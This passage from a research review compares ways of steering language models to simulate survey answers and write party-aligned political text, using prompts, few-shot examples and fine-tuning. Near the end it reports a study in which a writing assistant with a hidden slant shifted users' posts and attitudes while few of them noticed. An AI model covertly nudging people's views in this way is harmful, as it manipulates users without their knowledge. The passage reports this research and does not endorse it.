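| Statistical model trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical model trained on other respondents, same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

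For the 3,544 respondents to the GSS, the best language model was worth about 100 extra interviews, and the statistical model trained on earlier years was worth about 270. The best language models, GPT-5-mini on the NHIS and GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning on the GSS, were both prompted, so fine-tuned Qwen3 was not the best on either survey. But Qwen3 is probably a weaker model than GPT-5, and the published averages include only the best language model on each survey, so they do not show whether fine-tuning made Qwen3 more accurate than examples in the prompt did.

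Wei and Zhu compare accuracy on one question, which asked people to rate their own health. Predictions from a prompted GPT-5-mini had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about what a statistical model would reach after training on a little under 1,000 people's answers. The statistical model reached 0.33 with 100 people's answers, 0.46 with 1,000 and 0.49 with 5,000.

Self-rated health is unusually predictable from a person's circumstances. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to an R² of about 0.2 and a potential gain of about 24%, compared with an average of 2.6% across the health questions. The language models may also have been at a disadvantage because each gave a single answer, sampled with some randomness. When a statistical model is unsure, it can predict a value between two answers, which leaves less error to correct.

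Without the correction, the language models' averages were sometimes badly wrong, by as much as 0.98 standard deviations on the GSS and 1.37 on the NHIS. With the correction, getting the national average right doesn't make a model more useful, because the survey already supplies that average. The model has to predict how people differ from one another, which is what language models tend to do worst.

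### Ten examples or fewer

A handful of examples gives ordinary fine-tuning little to learn from. *COLD-STEER* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) instead calculates how a single training step on the examples would change a model's activations, then adds that change while the model processes a new question. This requires access to the model's internals but no training.

Let Z stand for the activations at one layer. For each of N examples, the method computes the gradient of the loss Lᵢ, which shows how the activations would have to change to make the wanted answer likelier. It then averages these gradients and subtracts the result from the activations for the new question:

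Z′ = Z − (η/N) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂Zᵢ

where η sets the strength of the change. In this version, called COLD-Kernel, the change is the same for every new question. A second version, COLD-FD, adapts it to the question. It runs the model once with its normal weights and once with weights moved very slightly along the gradient, and scales up the difference.

Sharma and Trivedi tested both versions on OpinionQA with Llama-2 7B, an early chat model. They targeted eight groups defined by party, race or sex. They used ten random examples, each showing the target group's real answer shares, and tested on separate questions. They also used the examples to train a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. The table shows results averaged over the groups, and lower is better in both columns.

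| Method | Total variation distance | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| COLD-FD | 0.67 | 2.2 |
| COLD-Kernel | 0.47 | 0.9 |

COLD-Kernel did best for every group, so with ten examples, simulating one training step worked better than training a vector. But its predictions were poor. In Meister and colleagues' version of OpinionQA, which covers partly different groups, predicting equal shares for every answer gave a distance of only 0.38.

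The improvement may not reflect much knowledge of the groups either. Spreading out overly concentrated token probabilities in the same way for every question could easily improve the score on its own.

Sharma and Trivedi tested few-shot prompts on seven behaviours, including refusing requests and flattering the user, but do not report few-shot results on OpinionQA. On average, the same Llama-2 model chose the wanted behaviour 62% of the time without steering, 56% with ten examples in the prompt and 84% with COLD-FD, which used fifty examples. COLD-FD did better than the other version on behaviours but worse on opinion distributions.

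In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues compared a wider range of methods, but they steered emotions and personality traits, not opinions. They also did not try to match any real person or group. Most of their results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The few-shot prompts contained five statements typical of someone feeling the target emotion. SFT ran for 2,048 training steps and DPO for 128, both on larger collections of emotional text. The test tasks, such as completing an ambiguous story, differed from the training data.

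With five examples in the prompt, 85% of the model's open-ended replies expressed the target emotion, as judged by another language model. Naming the emotion without examples reached 75%, about the same as SFT (74%) and the best usable form of activation steering (75%). DPO reached 58%. When the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, the prompts always worked, while SFT worked 47% of the time and DPO 34%.

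The results depended heavily on the form of the training data. The five statements came from a collection of short emotional vignettes. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues used that collection for SFT, only 5.5% of the open-ended replies expressed the target emotion. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the training format, which may be little help in a different task, whereas a prompt can also tell the model how to use the examples.

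Examples can also push a model too far. After seeing five statements typical of an extravert, the model gave answers to one personality test that almost all received the highest possible score for extraversion. That is good control over a single trait, but a simulated population of such people would have little variety. Fine-tuning with SFT and DPO changed the model's answers to a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but had less effect on its behaviour in described situations and on its essays. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice surveys might likewise give the right survey answers without expressing the same opinions in its own words.

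### When each method wins

The amount of data explains much of the difference between the Baltimore and SubPOP results. The Baltimore models trained on about 2,500 individual answers, and one person's answer gives little information about how opinion divides. SubPOP has about 70,000 distributions, each summarising many people's answers. The Baltimore prompts were also much richer than a short description of a group, so training had less to add.

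Someone who wants a model to express one attitude should therefore start with a few examples. To reproduce the distribution of answers in a group, fine-tuning is better if the model is small and open-weight and results are available for thousands of questions, even if the new questions and groups differ from those in the training data. With about a hundred respondents, it is better to put each simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt, and to fine-tune only if the simulated answers vary too little. When hundreds or thousands of people have already answered the question of interest, a conventional statistical model is likely to be more useful than a language model steered by either method.

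The choice between fine-tuning and prompting is least clear for the strongest current models. Bang and colleagues greatly improved these models' estimates by showing them other results from the same survey, which are far more relevant than SubPOP's five examples from other surveys. None of the fine-tuning experiments trained a model this strong on thousands of questions. Such training could teach a model how groups generally differ, but the model would still need new results in the prompt to know what people said in a particular week's poll.

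## Which method writes political opinions most faithfully?

Fine-tuned models have usually written the most human-like political text, especially when their training contrasts one party's comments with another's. But most tests measure wording much more than whether a text takes the position that the party or person holds. There is too little evidence on the accuracy of those positions to rank fine-tuning above a good few-shot prompt.

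A model can copy a party's vocabulary while arguing against its positions, or argue for them in the bland tone of a chatbot. Multiple-choice surveys do not test how a model writes, so their results are not enough to tell which method writes better.

### Comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament

Stammbach and colleagues made an early comparison in 2024, using Smartvote comments by Swiss parliamentary candidates and prompts that named a party, a language and an issue. The training data contained about 93,000 comments on 203 issues. For evaluation, they set aside 14 issues that were new in the 2023 questionnaire, so a fine-tuned model could not do well just by repeating what a party had already said about an issue.

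Without examples, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote almost the same comment for every party. Asked whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education, it answered yes for all four governing parties, including the right-wing Swiss People's Party. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote for that party that promoting low-achieving pupils was not the solution, and for the centre-right Liberals that schools were the responsibility of the cantons. Stammbach and colleagues then had GPT-4o summarise each set of comments. It described a broad consensus among the parties in ChatGPT's comments, but disagreements in the fine-tuned model's comments about the role of the cantons and whether pupils already have enough opportunities.

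### How ORPO separates the parties

The fine-tuned model in this example learned by *odds ratio preference optimization* (ORPO), which combines SFT with a comparison between two replies. For each prompt, the preferred reply y_w was a real comment by a member of the named party. The rejected reply y_l was a comment on the same issue, in the same language, by a member of another party. The loss is

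L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_OR = −log σ(log [odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)])

where odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x)), and P is the average probability per token (a geometric mean). The constant λ sets the weight of the comparison.

Suppose the model gives the party's own comment a P of 0.30 and the other party's comment 0.25. The odds are 0.43 and 0.33, their ratio is 1.29, and L_OR is 0.58. If training moves the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.20, the ratio rises to 2.15 and L_OR falls to 0.38. SFT would reward only the rise from 0.30 to 0.35. SFT could also make the other party's comment more likely, because two comments on the same issue share much of their vocabulary. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model for comparison.

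The second term could also make parties sound more different than they are. It favors phrases that only one party uses over phrases that every party uses, because the shared phrases appear equally often in preferred and rejected comments. The SFT term works against this exaggeration by rewarding everything in the party's real comments, including the shared phrases.

### Scores for wording, variety and accuracy

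Stammbach and colleagues scored the comments with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and MAUVE uses these numbers to group similar texts. It then compares the share of all human texts that fall in each group with the share of all generated texts that do. A score of 1 means the shares match in every group, and a score near 0 means the human and generated texts rarely fall in the same groups.

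| Model and method | 7 development issues | 7 test issues | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, ORPO | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

ORPO was the most faithful method on both sets of issues. The few-shot prompt did as well as SFT on the development issues and better on the test issues.

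The researchers also measured how many words the comments for different parties had in common, as a share of all the words in either comment. Few-shot prompting and SFT each reduced this overlap by about 30% compared with ChatGPT without examples, and ORPO roughly halved it, to 0.24. Less overlap is better than writing the same comment for every party, but the overlap should match that between the parties' real comments. A model that exaggerates the parties' differences would have too little overlap.

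Neither score measures whether a comment takes the side of the party it was written for. Stammbach and colleagues appear to have computed MAUVE on all parties' comments together. If so, a model that swapped the Greens' comments with the People's Party's would get the same score.

Human judgement is the better evidence on this point. An annotator with a Swiss political science background compared pairs of comments from four of the models, with real comments for reference, and preferred ORPO's in about 60% of cases. The annotator agreed moderately with the researchers on 40 comparisons that the researchers had discussed at length with the mayor of a Swiss city (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.84 when ties were excluded.

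The researchers then looked at why comments lost. Of the 68 comparisons that involved ORPO and did not tie, the losing comment was inaccurate in 35, and ORPO won 60% of these. The losing comment was less nuanced in 27, and ORPO won only 44% of these. The remaining six split evenly. ORPO's comments thus seemed more accurate but slightly less nuanced than the others. In total, ORPO won about 36 of the 68, or 53%, which is lower than the overall 60%, perhaps because the two calculations treat ties differently. Chance alone would produce at least 36 wins about a third of the time, so the human evidence for ORPO is much weaker than the evidence from MAUVE scores.

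### Method or model?

The Swiss study used different models for few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. Few-shot examples raised ChatGPT's MAUVE score from 0.24 to 0.49, while SFT raised Llama 3's from 0.08 to 0.38 and ORPO raised it to 0.64. The study didn't test few-shot prompting on Llama 3 or fine-tune ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 0.49 and 0.64 comes from the method. ORPO and SFT are easier to compare because both fine-tuned the same Llama 3 model on the same comments.

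Even that comparison may understate how well SFT can do, because Stammbach and colleagues took the training settings from earlier work and did not tune them for this task. They also tried DPO and the older method with a reward model, but dropped both after a first look at the output. Unsuitable settings could explain this failure as easily as DPO's pull towards majority views could. The researchers expected that other preference-based methods could match ORPO.

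Few organisations have as much text from each party as the Swiss data, in which the ten parties with the most comments supplied between about 3,600 and 15,600 each. *ParliaBench* (2025) fine-tuned models on speeches from the British parliament and found that how closely a model matched a party's language depended mainly on how much training text there was and how coherent the party's ideology was. When a party changes its positions, a user can put its latest comments into a prompt the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model needs new training.

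### Examples and fine-tuning on the same model

Two later studies separated the effect of the method from that of the model, though they tested replies on social media instead of party comments. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) collected English and German replies to political posts on X from the first half of 2023. They gave Qwen3 8B three earlier posts and one user's replies to them, with the replies formatted as the assistant's earlier turns, followed by a fourth post to answer. They then fine-tuned the same model on 5,000 such prompts per language and tested both versions on 1,000 prompts from other users.

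| Similarity to human replies | English, examples only | English, also fine-tuned | German, examples only | German, also fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, readability and emotion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Grammar | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Topic and sentiment | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Groups of similar meaning | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning brought the replies closer to human ones on every measure. Given only examples, the model wrote more complicated sentences than people do and sounded more positive. A classifier also recognised these replies more easily than the fine-tuned model's, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.64 in English and 0.83 compared with 0.69 in German, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

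The similarity scores compare averages over all the replies, so they do not show whether the model gave any particular user the right opinion.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) was less encouraging about fine-tuning. The researchers had nine open-weight models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's main politics forum in the manner of particular users. They gave the models more help in stages and trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. Describing the user made almost no difference. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2% to 6%, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning the models as well tended to help instruction-tuned models, but made the text of some pretrained models easier to recognise.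 The pretrained models were generally the hardest to tell from people, but even with the best set-up for each of them, the classifier was right about 75% to 85% of the time.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Qwen3 8B is an instruction-tuned model, and such models gained most from fine-tuning in Pagan and colleagues' tests. Münker and colleagues' prompts also held only three examples, which left more for training to add. Both studies kept the examples in the prompt after fine-tuning, so they show what training adds to examples but not whether training or examples work better alone.

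Pagan and colleagues also measured how similar the embedding of each generated reply was to that of the user's real reply. The set-ups that were hardest to recognise as AI scored lower than a plain description of the user. Typical similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

The researchers tested whether one reply could both sound human and match the meaning of the real reply. They generated twenty candidates for each post, then separately picked the one closest in meaning to the real reply and the one a classifier was most likely to mistake for human writing. The two picks matched only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance alone would give 5%, so sounding like a person and writing what that person wrote are evidently different goals. However, similarity in meaning is an imperfect measure of shared opinion, because people who agree can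 make different points, and a reply for a policy can closely resemble a reply against it.

### Training towards an ideology

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to take a political side. It used posts from Truth Social, a platform with a mostly conservative audience, to train models towards the right, and posts from Democratic-leaning Reddit communities to train them towards the left. A larger Llama model filtered the posts and wrote an instruction that each could answer. For a second version, the larger model also wrote one reply on the intended side and one on the opposite side, and the researchers trained on these pairs with DPO.

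Both versions moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass questionnaire and in GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers. Training on raw posts without instructions worked poorly. The study did not include persona prompts or few-shot examples, so it does not show that fine-tuning was necessary.

*PoliTune* shows that DPO can teach a model to argue for a side, so the failed Swiss attempts seem less likely to reflect a general limit of the method. The two replies in each *PoliTune* training pair always opposed each other, while a rejected Swiss comment could come from a party that agreed with the preferred comment.

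When asked whether inflation matters more than unemployment, the model trained on real posts generated "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." The DPO version generated a long answer about stagnant wages and purchasing power. Agiza and colleagues count the longer answer as an improvement in quality, but the short one, though muddled, may be more faithful to how people post.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with persona prompts. They trained Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B towards five American political positions, from progressive left to conservative right, on politicians' statements and other material. The prompts for the unmodified models named the position but gave no examples. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the gap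 between the progressive-left and centrist models was 2.4 points with prompts and 7.4 with fine-tuning.

A wider gap is not necessarily more accurate. Paschalides and colleagues also had the models decide whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress, and compared the resulting ideology scores with those of real members. The fine-tuned model came closer to the real average in only eight of the 15 combinations of model and position, although they conclude that fine-tuning consistently did better. Prompting came closer for the progressive left on all three models. None of these tests scored written opinions, although much of the training data consisted of them.

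Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, directly compared few-shot examples with fine-tuning, using written answers from one model, GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned it on 200 economics questions, with answers in measured academic prose that leaned either right or left. For the few-shot version, they put five of these questions and answers into the prompt, and repeated the test with five random selections. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated the political lean of the replies. Three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the fine-tuned models' replies very similar ratings.

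On new economics questions, five examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On subjects outside the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment, fine-tuning shifted the answers more, and right-leaning examples in the prompt had little effect on most subjects. Fine-tuning moved the answers on these subjects by an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even fine-tuning on musical taste, with answers that favoured either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop, shifted the model's politics. The prompts held only five examples, while fine-tuning used 200, so longer prompts might have narrowed the gap.

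Some of this spread could be realistic, since people with conservative views on taxes often have conservative views on crime. The study has no answers from real people to compare against, so it's unclear how much spread would be right. It is harder to argue that the extreme replies reflect the views of anyone who wrote like the training data. The right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out far-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions about far-left views. This looks more like a general loss of caution than a consistent ideology.

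For someone who wants arguments on one subject, a few examples therefore seem to achieve most of the effect of fine-tuning, with less risk of changing the model's views on other subjects. Mixing ordinary assistant data into the training reduced the spread to other subjects but did not remove it, and the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift.

### Keeping a writing assistant on one side

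A prompt can also stop steering the model when a user's text argues the other way. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran into this problem when building a writing assistant on GPT-3. The assistant suggested continuations as people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A hidden instruction before the text told the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. When writers argued strongly for the opposite view, the suggestions supported the writers' view instead.

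Jakesch and colleagues solved this by inserting a second instruction just before the writer's last sentence, asking for one more sentence supporting the assigned side. Neither instruction contained an example of an opinion, so the experiment did not test few-shot conditioning. But the writer's sentences acted much like examples of the opposite view, and the repeated instruction had to outweigh them. Placing it near the end probably helped, just as the last example had a strong influence in Haller and colleagues' questionnaires.

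Control over the assistant's opinions was good but incomplete. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the assigned view, compared with 62% when it was finishing a sentence the writer had begun. The researchers had also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did not consistently express the intended opinion. They report this in one sentence, without figures, so it is weak evidence against fine-tuning, which later made models consistently take one side in *PoliTune* and in Graham and colleagues' experiments.

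The assistant changed what people wrote and, to a lesser extent, what they said they thought. The experiment had 1,506 American participants, about a third of whom wrote without an assistant. Compared with this group, writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good for society, and writers with a critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those without one. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects on attitudes were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

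Convenience explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect was smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Few noticed the slant; only 10% of writers who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

The later study *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that biased suggestions also shifted attitudes in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, about which people may hold firmer views than they do about social media. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told the magazine that changing the minds of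 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. The 2023 experiment measured opinions within minutes of the writing task, so it cannot show whether such a change would last until people vote. It also did not measure how the finished posts affected readers.

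## Can a model be trained to follow examples of opinions?

Fine-tuning can make a model better at using examples of opinions. So far, though, it has improved the probabilities the model gives to people's answers much more than the model's best guess. The two best-documented methods are Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a small separate network, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains the language model itself. The Spectrum Tuning paper also found that ordinary assistant training weakens a model's ability to follow examples.

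### Training once for many groups

A model fine-tuned on one group's answers needs new training for the next group. An alternative is to fine-tune it on few-shot prompts from many groups. Each training item contains some answers from one group or person, followed by another answer from the same source, which the model learns to predict. The next item comes from a different source, so memorising one group's views helps little. What carries over is the skill of working out a group's views from examples, and a new group then needs only examples. Machine-learning researchers call this *meta-learning*. Training minimises

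−log P(new answer | new question, examples from the same group)

averaged over many groups and many choices of examples.

A model needs training data from different groups to learn to follow examples of opinions. This is why the examples didn't help when Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on few-shot prompts from a single country.

The same approach works for individuals. *Aplaud* (2026) defines the task as predicting a person's answers to unseen survey questions from their earlier answers. This would be useful because contacting respondents again is often expensive or impossible.

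### A small network that reads the examples

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a much smaller transformer to predict what share of a group chooses each answer to a question. The language model turns each question, joined to one of its possible answers, into an embedding. For the example questions, the small transformer receives these embeddings along with the group's actual shares. For a new question, it receives zeros in place of the shares and predicts the real values. A last step rescales the predictions for each question to sum to one.

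In each round of training, Group Preference Optimization (GPO) picks a group at random, shows the network what share of the group chose some of the answers, and has it predict the shares for the others. The network gets no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling them cannot change its prediction, as it can with a few-shot prompt. On GlobalOpinionQA, where a score of 1 is a perfect match, GPO scored 0.80 to 0.82, and a standard transformer that took the order into account scored 0.77 to 0.78.

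Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 American groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained it on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. The embeddings came from two early chat models, Alpaca-7B and Llama-2 13B. GPO received each test group's answers to 15 questions with Alpaca and 20 with Llama-2. They compared GPO with persona prompts, few-shot prompts, SFT on each test group's examples, a reward model for each group, and fine-tuning the whole language model on few-shot prompts from the training groups.

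GPO did best on both datasets. On OpinionQA it scored 7.1% higher on average than the second-best method, fine-tuning the language model on few-shot prompts. On GlobalOpinionQA it beat the second-best method by 8.4%. The OpinionQA gain is large because scores on that dataset are already close to 1. An improvement from 0.87 to 0.93, for instance, cuts the distance from 1 nearly in half, from 0.13 to 0.07. Fine-tuning the whole model also took about 4.7 times as long as training GPO.

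Supervised fine-tuning on a few examples of a group's opinions beat both kinds of prompt. A model given the few-shot prompt did worse than the same model without steering, perhaps partly because of the prompt's design. The prompt showed the group's percentages for the example questions, then asked the model to pick a single answer as a member of the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained nothing like this format.

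The table illustrates the results with a question about how worried people are about climate change. It shows the percentage of each group who are "very worried".

| Group | Real answer | GPO with Alpaca | Persona prompt, Alpaca | Persona prompt, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69 | 50 | 41 | 32 |
| Hindus | 66 | 77 | 35 | 43 |
| Asian Americans | 55 | 52 | 36 | 95 |
| Jews | 48 | 26 | 29 | 39 |
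| College graduates | 45 | 45 | 41 | 39 |
| Did not finish high school | 40 | 38 | 39 | 3 |

With persona prompts, Alpaca gives nearly the same answers for every group, while Llama-2's answers differ greatly between groups. GPO's error is within three points for three of the groups but 22 points for Jewish respondents.

Adding an embedding of the group's description to GPO's input lowered its scores slightly, by 0.01 to 0.02. The small network has no information about the world beyond its training data, so a group's name is much less useful to it than to a language model.

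GPO was tested on new groups, but apparently not on new questions. All the groups in a dataset answered the same survey, so the training data included other groups' answers to the test questions. The American groups also overlap, since one respondent can be Asian, Hindu and a college graduate. Much of the task was therefore to adjust a known national answer for a new group. The average of the training groups' answers would have been a natural baseline, and might have scored well. The fine-tuned language model also had the advantage of training on other groups' answers, but the prompts and SFT on each group did not.

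GPO also did best at predicting individuals' answers. Zhao and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of OpinionQA's 15 surveys and 30 answers from each person, using 12 as examples and predicting the other 18. This time they trained the network on 40% of the people and tested it on the rest.

### From multiple choice to written replies

GPO scores each answer in a list, so it can't write a reply. Zhao and colleagues outline, but have not tested, an extension in which the language model writes several replies, GPO scores them for the target group, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Always choosing the highest-scoring reply would give only the group's favourite view. To represent a divided group, a program would have to draw replies in proportion to the predicted shares.

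*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to open-ended replies with preference-based fine-tuning. Each training prompt contains several earlier choices by one user, each between two replies, followed by a new request. The model then learns from that user's choice between two replies to the new request. Because the earlier choices show whose taste applies, the model can learn opposite preferences for different users without their training pairs conflicting.

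For the loss, they suggest DPO or a related method, IPO. IPO's loss is

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h, as in the DPO loss, is the change in the log-odds of the preferred reply. The loss is smallest at a finite value of h. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, or odds multiplied by about 148. DPO has no such target when the pairs all agree, and keeps rewarding a larger h.

In a variant of the method, the model first writes a description of the user based on the earlier choices, then uses it to reply. Singh and colleagues trained on more than a million synthetic preferences. The model's replies beat an unpersonalised model's 87% of the time in automatic evaluations with synthetic users, and won 70% of the time in a study with real people. Replies may have been easier to tailor to the synthetic users, because the researchers rewrote those users' profiles until they implied clear preferences.

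These tests covered reviews, explanations for readers with different levels of education, and general questions. Singh and colleagues avoided controversial topics, so the results do not show that the method would reproduce political views. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) also infers a user's preferences from a few choices and adapts both a reward model and the language model to them.

### Eliciting a skill and overriding a default

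In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. In the first, which they call *capability elicitation*, the examples only show the model which of its skills to use. If a prompt contains three English sentences with French translations, the right translation of a fourth doesn't depend on who wrote the first three. The second use requires an ability they call *in-context steerability*. If a prompt contains a stranger's answers to survey questions, the model has to predict what that person would say next, even when it would otherwise be most likely to give a different answer.

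They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that require steerability, such as predicting one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements of hate speech. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot replies a person prefers, which is close to what instruction tuning optimises. On eight ordinary benchmarks, with the same kind of few-shot prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, left it about the same in 13 and lowered it in 2. (Each set of published counts falls one short of its total.)

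The prompt format is unlikely to explain the difference, because Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats on each instruction-tuned model and kept the best. They gave the pretrained models plain text. Haller and colleagues gave pretrained models a chat layout, which may explain why they found the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B more accurate than the pretrained version.

Jang and colleagues also kept the prompt format fixed and varied only how much instruction tuning the model had. They took the difference between Qwen2.5's weights before and after instruction tuning and added varying amounts of it to the pretrained model. They told the model to answer with particular probabilities. The total variation distance from those targets was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. The targets were stated numbers, not opinions, but the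 steady rise suggests that instruction tuning itself causes the problem.

Instruction tuning does not damage every use of the model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. In one test, the models answered in their own words as members of a group being interviewed, and another model matched the replies to the survey's answer options. In the other, the models directly estimated the percentage of the group that chose each option. The prompts identified the group but gave no examples of its opinions. The table shows total variation distances from the survey results, where lower is better. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.271.

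| Model | Interviews, pretrained | Interviews, instruction-tuned | Stated percentages, pretrained | Stated percentages, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The pretrained models were much better at simulating individual respondents, but the instruction-tuned models were usually better at stating percentages. The pretrained models made the differences between groups about 30% too small, and the instruction-tuned models made them about twice their real size. A pollster who needs only the shares is therefore still better off asking an instruction-tuned model for percentages. A pretrained model is better for simulating people, though its interviews were barely more accurate on this measure than assuming equal shares.

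Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give models defaults too strong for examples to override, or may focus too much on tasks with a single right answer. They did not compare models after each stage of training, so they could not separate these possible causes.

### How Spectrum Tuning works

Spectrum Tuning is supervised fine-tuning on long few-shot prompts. Its data come from *Spectrum Suite*, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks consist of one person's answers, including 3,000 sets of answers from OpinionQA respondents and 7,452 sets of votes from online town halls. Others are lists in which any item would be acceptable, such as haikus and baby names, or random outcomes, such as card draws and flips of biased coins.

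Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a task, with its description and a set of examples. An example has an output, such as a survey answer, and often an input, such as the question.
2. Shuffle the examples.
3. Put the description first, but leave it out one time in five.
4. Add the examples one after another, with an end marker after each output.
5. Have the model predict every output from the text before it, and add up the penalties, −log P(output | everything before it). The descriptions and inputs carry no penalty. If the description is missing, the first output carries none either.
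6. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The program goes through the data only once, which limits memorisation. The model has seen no examples when it predicts the first output in a list, so it learns to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. From later outputs, it learns to revise those probabilities as examples accumulate. Because the outputs are shuffled, it also learns that their order carries no information.

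Sorensen and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of the three models and took only the format markers from the instruction-tuned versions. Training on 38,800 sequences took 16 to 30 hours on four data-centre GPUs. Unlike GPO, the trained models learn mainly from single answers rather than group percentages, and they can still write text.

### One person's answers to the World Values Survey

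All the test tasks came from sources outside the training data. One of them used answers from 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The model saw some of a person's answers, such as those on trust in the press, worries about terrorism and the importance of leisure, and predicted the next one. The researchers averaged scores over prompts with one to 21 earlier answers. Some answers were facts about the person, such as an ethnic group recorded with a country code, so a single example could reveal where someone lived.

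| Model and training | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, pretrained | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B, pretrained | 41.1% | 1.74 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 40.6% | 4.35 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3 14B, Spectrum Tuning | 44.3% | 1.48 | 0.017 |
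| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 41.6% | 1.57 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 39.4% | 1.76 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spectrum Tuning | 41.7% | 1.42 | 0.005 |

Accuracy is how often the model's top choice was the person's real answer. The loss is the average of −log P(real answer), so it also depends on how much probability the model gave that answer when its top choice was wrong. Gemma's losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the real answer of about 22% for the pretrained model, 1.7% for the instruction-tuned one and 26% after Spectrum Tuning.

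Two models can be right equally often and still have very different losses. Suppose two models each pick the right one of four answers 40% of the time. If the first gives its choice a probability of 40% and the other three answers 20% each, its average loss is 1.33. If the second gives its choice 99.7% and the other three 0.1% each, its average loss is 4.15. Instruction tuning similarly made Gemma far too confident, while lowering its accuracy by fewer than two points.

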